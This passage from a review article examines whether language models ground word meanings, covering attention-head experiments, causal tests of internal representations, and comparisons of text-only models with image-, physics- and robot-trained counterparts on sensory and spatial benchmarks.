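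The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for notes on the scene and one for speech. The "book" in the notes and the spoken "book" were as different to the model as "book" and "giraffe", so it couldn't succeed by repeating a token it had just read. It had to learn which tokens went together through ordinary next-token training.

For the test, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten contexts for each of 100 common nouns, and people checked them. In one, the child asks for a new book in the scene description and then says "I love this", and the model should predict "book" as the next spoken word. In the mismatched version, the scene description has another of the nouns, such as "toy", in place of "book", but the researchers still measure the probability that the next spoken word is "book".

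They express that probability as surprisal, s = −ln P, the same quantity as the penalty in next-token training. The grounding information gain of a word is how much its surprisal falls when the scene matches:

G = average of ( s with a mismatched scene − s with the matching scene )

The average covers the ten contexts and the 99 wrong nouns. If a matching scene raises the probability of "book" from 0.05 to 0.20, the surprisal falls from 3.00 to 1.61, a gain of 1.39. This equals ln 4 because the probability quadrupled, and a rise from 0.005 to 0.02 gives the same gain. A large gain therefore shows that the scene affects the prediction, but not that the model would output "book".

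In Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, surprisal with a matching scene kept falling during training, while surprisal with a mismatched scene soon levelled off. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer type of network. In LSTMs, an older type, the two stayed close together. Wu and colleagues think this is because an LSTM compresses everything it has read into one running summary and can't look back at a particular earlier token.

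Wu and colleagues also checked whether the gain merely reflected how often a word's two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. In Transformers and Mamba-2, these counts predicted the gain well early in training and less well later, even as the gain kept growing. The researchers conclude that the models went beyond co-occurrence, but frequent pairs may instead have reached their limit first and rarer ones caught up. The LSTMs are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because the counts predicted the LSTMs' small gains increasingly well, but those gains barely grew.

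### The attention heads that carry the link

Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a 12-layer model, Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each head's connections affected the training loss. The connections from the scene word to the position where the model predicts the spoken word had the strongest effect in layers 7 to 9.

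The researchers called a head an "aggregate head" if at least 30% of its total effect ran along that connection. A "gather head" collects information from earlier tokens into the scene word. To test whether these heads matter, the researchers set their outputs to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random heads. The table shows the results after 20,000 training steps, when the unaltered model's surprisal was 4.77.

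| | Average number | Average layer | Surprisal with these heads off | Surprisal with random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather heads | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 6.7 | 7.5 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85, which cuts the spoken word's probability by more than half. Switching off the gather heads did not raise it. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because they show that the model's predictions depend on the link. Even with the link intact, the right word had a surprisal of 4.77, which corresponds to a probability of just under 1%.

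The image experiment used photographs instead of notes, and questions and answers about the photographs instead of speech. DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, turned each photograph into vectors, one for each patch. For mismatched scenes, an image generator painted over the object. The gap between matched and mismatched scenes remained, but it was smaller than with the notes.

Late in training, about 13 attention heads met a stricter threshold of 90%. Switching them off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87. Wu and colleagues also found heads with this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized multimodal model, but did not switch them off.

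### Is this grounding?

The child-speech experiment does not show grounding in Harnad's sense, because the scene is itself text, written by a transcriber. The model learned that one symbol goes with another. Someone could learn the same kind of thing from a Chinese–Japanese word list without knowing either language. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to each other.

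The set-up also skips the hardest step in Harnad's account, where the learner has to find the features that separate horses from mules. In the set-up, every book in every scene is the same token, because a person has already decided what counts as a book.

The image experiment is a stronger case of grounding. The model had to learn which visual patterns go with "book" without labelled patches, although DINOv2 supplied ready-made visual features. This comes close to Steels's standard, which requires a method for deciding which objects a word fits.

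Neither experiment provides much evidence about whether the word "brick" is grounded in GPT-3. The heads link a word to something in the current context, and a text-only model that compares a brick with a sponge is given no scene to link those words to.

### Do internal maps guide the answers?

Pavlick points out that without evidence of a causal role, a critic can dismiss any structure inside a model as a by-product. Researchers usually look for such evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Gurnee and Tegmark had Llama-2-7B complete a sentence about when a song, film or book was written, and found that fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade it predicted. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports similar control over the numbers that models state, by changing activations along a single direction.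 In *More than Correlation* (2023), moving a small model's representation of a city towards the city's true location made the model better at naming the country.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, did the same with relations such as "above". They found a direction for each relation in the activations of a small Llama 3.2 model, then added one of these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model answered with the added relation in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

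They conclude that the model uses an internal space to answer. But they found the directions using sentences that contained the relation words, and added them just before the model replied, so adding the direction for "left" may only make the word "left" more likely. A better test would be to ask the model something that follows from the new position, such as which object is now nearest the door. Pavlick describes a study of this kind, in which researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in a model's internal record, and the model's predictions about his achievements changed to match.

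Models can also contain information that they barely use. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice spatial questions without letting them reason first. Probes recovered the relative positions of objects about equally well from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (R² of 0.38) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.37), but Llama answered 4% of the English questions correctly and Qwen 49%. Llama's score is far below what guessing would give, so it probably mishandled the answer format. For questions about which way something faces, the probes recovered almost no information from any of the models, which fits models' poor results on viewpoint questions.

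In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted an agent's position in a 39-cell grid from its activations. The top prediction was within one step of the true cell 95.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 60.8% afterwards. The activations recorded the position less precisely after reasoning, though the written reasoning may have contained some of that information instead.

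*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" if researchers can read it but it has no causal effect on the response. Lepori and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and showed four open models a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. The models' activations came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The models could name a valid next word when they continued the walk directly, but they often failed when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came a few tokens later.

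In a harder task, the models had to learn a rule such as "move two cells down" from examples and apply it to a new word. They got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid and did worse on most other layouts. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Leading commercial reasoning models also solved the task only some of the time.

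## Does training on images, video or action close the gap?

Further training on pictures, video or a robot's movements can give a language model some of the contact with the world that text lacks. If the lack of that contact causes the models' failures, this training should also improve their answers to text-only questions. It will make little difference to most of those answers if Chalmers's argument is right.

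### Comparing a model with its own parent

Most comparisons between text-only and multimodal models reveal little about the effect of images. GPT-4 matched people's sensory ratings of words much better than GPT-3.5 did, but the two also differ in their text data and later training, and probably in size.

A better comparison uses the way developers build many open multimodal models. They take a finished text-only model and attach a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors the model can process alongside words. They then continue training on pictures paired with captions, questions and answers. The parent and the new model are about the same size and share the same original text training. Researchers can give both the same questions in words, without pictures, and calculate how much of the distance to people the extra training covered:

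share of gap closed = (multimodal score − text-only score) / (human score − text-only score)

If the parent scores 60%, the multimodal model 65% and people 85%, the share is 5/25, or 20%.

The two models still differ in more than exposure to images, because the multimodal model also trained on the text of captions and answers and may have had instruction tuning that its parent lacked. Image training can also improve a model in ways unrelated to the senses. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models on retrieving facts from long texts, such as which city a person lives in after a list of statements like "Mary lives in Paris". On one text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and its parent 62.6%, although the task requires no visual knowledge.

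To find out why, they trained a small network from scratch to match coloured shapes to labels. After training on written lists of up to eight shapes, it was 37.2% accurate on longer lists. Further training on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text, raised this to 69.5%. The network had first learned to find items by their position in the list, which fails on longer lists. That shortcut doesn't work with pictures, so it learned to match items by content. Adding meaningless filler to the text, without pictures, raised accuracy to 57.5%, so part of the gain came from practice with longer inputs.

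### Questions about the five senses

The study by Yang and colleagues is a closer test of grounding. They wrote 1,400 four-option questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell that people should be able to answer by imagining the experience. The questions include whether frying or steaming fish is louder, which fruit has the roughest skin, which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn, and whether your elbows are above your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Seven graduate students scored 86.0%. The table covers the four pairs of models that answered these questions.

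| Text-only parent and multimodal model | Text-only (%) | Multimodal (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 38.3 | 41.6 | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 6% |
| Qwen2 7B, Qwen2-VL 7B Instruct | 49.4 | 51.0 | 4% |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct, Qwen2-VL 72B Instruct | 62.3 | 63.9 | 7% |

The multimodal models did better in every pair, but only by 2.3 points on average, and Yang and colleagues conclude that they had no clear advantage. Instruction tuning alone can make a difference of this size. Qwen2 7B Instruct, which is also text-only, scored 47.8%, 1.5 points below the base version, while the multimodal version scored 1.6 points above it.

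Models did worst on sight, even though image training should help most with that sense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall at 69.0%, got 60.0% of the visual questions right, compared with 85.2% for people. On the other four senses, it scored 91.6% and people scored 88.0%. Claude has never touched, tasted or smelled anything, so lacking a sense isn't enough to make questions about it hard.

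The visual questions often require a further step, such as turning a digit, folding a rectangle or moving an arm. The sample reply in the prompt put the answer before the explanation, so models had little chance to work through that step first. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the visual scores are probably out of date. In *Artificial Phantasia*, the later reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better than people at combining rotated letters and shapes.

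Training on more text helped much more than training on images had. GPT-4o mini's score on 280 of the questions rose from 58.2% to 79.3% after it was trained on the other 1,120. Some of this gain probably came from learning the question writers' habits. Its score on questions about the attributes of colours rose from 57% to 100%, but people scored only 66% on the full set of these questions.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether models' vectors put a sensory adjective closer to its synonym than to its opposite, for example "small" closer to "little" than to "big". This is difficult to learn from text because opposites appear in similar sentences. The text-only BERT was right 72.2% of the time, more than any other model tested, while its image-trained counterpart VisualBERT scored 64.2%. In each of the other four pairs of text-only and image-trained models, the scores were less than a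 point apart. The earlier comparisons that Yang and colleagues review had mixed results. Pezzelle and colleagues (2021) found that multimodal models did better than BERT at judging how similar concrete words are, but Yun and colleagues (2021) found no significant gain on a set of tasks that included physical commonsense questions.

### What image training changes

Image training may help a model use knowledge it already has. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of multimodal and text-only models on yes/no questions about scene descriptions. The questions named objects by a broader category, such as "animal" for a dog in the description. The multimodal model did better in six pairs. But when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in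 most pairs did about equally well. The models' internal arrangement of categories was also nearly identical within each pair, with correlations of at least 0.95. Some of the gain could be the retrieval effect that Buzeta and colleagues found, since the model had to find the answer in a description.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether image-trained models form anything like a picture of what they read in *A failure of Imagination*. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, put the lines in random order, and asked the models to count each shape. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the finished drawing than with the code. With only the code, they did about as badly as their text-only counterparts, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo, even with worked examples and a chance to reason first. Probes also detected no more information about the shapes in the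 multimodal models' activations than in the text-only models'.

The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B to produce, from the code, the internal states that the original produced from the drawing. This training included no mention of counting shapes, but the copy usually counted them from code better than both the original and the text-only model. It also did better on drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the experiment used only one artificial task. Still, it suggests that visual information can improve answers about text, and that ordinary image training mostly fails to transfer that information to text.

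Adding a picture to a question about a word can make a model's answer worse. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), models rated how concrete words are on a scale from 1 to 5. The text-only Qwen2.5 had a typical error of 0.75, compared with 0.98 for Qwen2.5-VL without a picture. Adding a photograph retrieved for each word lowered Qwen2.5-VL's error on concrete words from 1.14 to 0.82 but raised it on abstract words from 0.77 to 1.07. Models tended to rate words as more concrete when they saw pictures. Fifty people who rated how easily words evoke a mental image showed no comparable decline when they saw pictures.

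### When the model can see the scene

Models make many mistakes even when they are given an image of the scene, though their failures on text questions may come from not applying what they learned from images. Kolari and colleagues asked models to count objects by their properties, for example how many things in a picture would still need electricity if someone took away two of the lamps. Two people who each answered 90 of the questions averaged 74%. The best of the 12 models in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, scored 39.9% on the full set. Among three newer models, OpenAI's o3 scored 52.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50.2%.

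Many of these errors seem to come from perception. The 32B model did slightly worse on questions that required only recognising objects or materials (39.2%) than on those about how objects work or relate to each other (43.1%). Kolari and colleagues examined 25 questions that both this model and at least one person got wrong. On nine of them, the model made a mistake that people would be very unlikely to make, such as counting a glass as a metal object. People's errors on the same questions came mostly from ambiguous wording. Such odd mistakes were uncommon for o3.

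*How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl et al., 2025) tested models on 1,112 questions about images and videos, mostly of robots at work. One question shows a robot holding an onion in a supermarket and asks for the next step, which is to put the onion in the bag. GPT-4o marked the final answers and separately scored the reasoning on ten criteria, such as safety and physical causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on final answers, at 60.6%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on reasoning. The reasoning scores are less reliable because Qwen2.5-VL 32B, one of the models tested, drafted the reference reasoning, which people then corrected.

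On 50 of the questions, three volunteers scored 80.9% and Gemini 60.0%. The gap was still about 20 points when the volunteers marked the answers, with scores of 84.5% and 65.0%. Motion also mattered on the questions that came with video, where Gemini scored 69.6% with the whole clip, 63.0% with eight frames and 51.9% with only the middle frame.

### A physics module for colliding objects

A system can also receive the physical state of a scene directly instead of through images. Pokora and Zhao, in *Grounded Physics Representations Enable Causal Reasoning in Language Models*, attached a network called PhysicsFormer to DistilGPT-2, a small text-only model. PhysicsFormer had learned to predict how simulated objects fall, roll and collide, and it takes 35 numbers for each object, including its position, velocity, mass and friction. An adapter turns its output into 64 vectors, which go in front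 of the question as if they were words. The whole system has 171 million parameters.

The test used CLEVRER, a set of questions about computer-generated videos of colliding objects. The system received the objects' state at one moment halfway through each video, and the larger models received the same quantities as text. The system answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59.4% for GPT-4o. Its lead was largest on questions about what would happen next, where it scored 63.4%, compared with 52.5% for the best of the larger models and 23.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did slightly better than the system on questions about what would happen if an object were removed.

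Most of the overall lead probably comes from familiarity with the benchmark. Pokora and Zhao trained the adapter on 90% of the 21,378 questions in one part of CLEVRER and tested it on the rest, while the larger models received no worked examples. When they blanked out the 64 physics vectors, DistilGPT-2 received the question and the options but nothing about the objects in the scene, and the system still scored 65.6%, more than any of its rivals. A likely explanation is that the questions and options contain patterns that a model can learn from examples. Pokora and Zhao suggest instead that training had moved most of the physics signal into the language model's weights, but the weights are the same for every scene and can't contain the position of a particular cube.

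Restoring the physics vectors added 3.6 points overall and 7.7 points on predicting what happens next, which is better evidence that the physics module helps. But the system depends heavily on the test's format. When the questions had no answer options, it replied "unknown" 99.45% of the time.

The comparison is also weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Pokora and Zhao acknowledge that prompting the rival models to reason step by step could narrow the gap. Predicting a collision from positions and velocities is largely arithmetic, which reasoning models do much better. The system had no sensory contact with the scene, since the numbers came from the simulation's records. Pokora and Zhao don't claim that it is grounded in Harnad's strict sense.

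### Training on a robot's movements

In the 2026 studies, vision-language-action models mostly answer questions much worse than the multimodal models they are built from. If acting in the world grounds words, they should answer better. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's PaliGemma with two robot models built from it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about pictures, including questions set in a robot's surroundings, and the average success rate on three sets of simulated handling tasks.

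| | General picture questions | State of an object | Spatial questions | Attributes of an object | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 44.4 | 21.7 | 32.4 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 15.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 91.3 |
| π0.5 merged with PaliGemma | 48.7 | 32.3 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 90.2 |

To produce the merged model, the researchers took the difference between the weights of π0.5 and PaliGemma, split it into many components and learned how much of each to keep. This recovered much of the ability to answer questions with almost no loss on the robot tasks, so one model can do both. The merged model still did worse than PaliGemma on every kind of question. However, the merging procedure rewarded similarity to PaliGemma's answers, so it was unlikely to reveal any improvement from robot training.

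In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), robot training lowered Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model that always answered "yes" would do far better, so the robot model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and we can't tell from the score whether it still had the knowledge. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that could no longer hold a coherent conversation even without pictures, and proposes a training method that prevents this by making the robot's actions depend more strongly on the instructions.

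Researchers disagree about whether mixing ordinary picture questions into robot training prevents the loss of earlier abilities. In *TwinBrainVLA*, an equal mixture did not prevent it. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which trained on both kinds of data together, kept most of its parent model's abilities but scored slightly lower on most general tests. The paper also reports a gain, which it attributes to picture-and-text data made from the robot recordings. If this is right, the gain came from more descriptions of robot scenes, not from the movements themselves.

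*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, reports only limited evidence on whether knowledge from the web survives action training, and notes that web data doesn't record forces or contact. Robot training doesn't automatically supply that information either, since the probes described earlier recovered mass and friction poorly from robot models' activations. A fairer test of whether action helps would start with a robot model that has kept its language ability and been trained on force measurements. Researchers could then ask it and the model it was built from, in words, whether a brick is heavier than a sponge.
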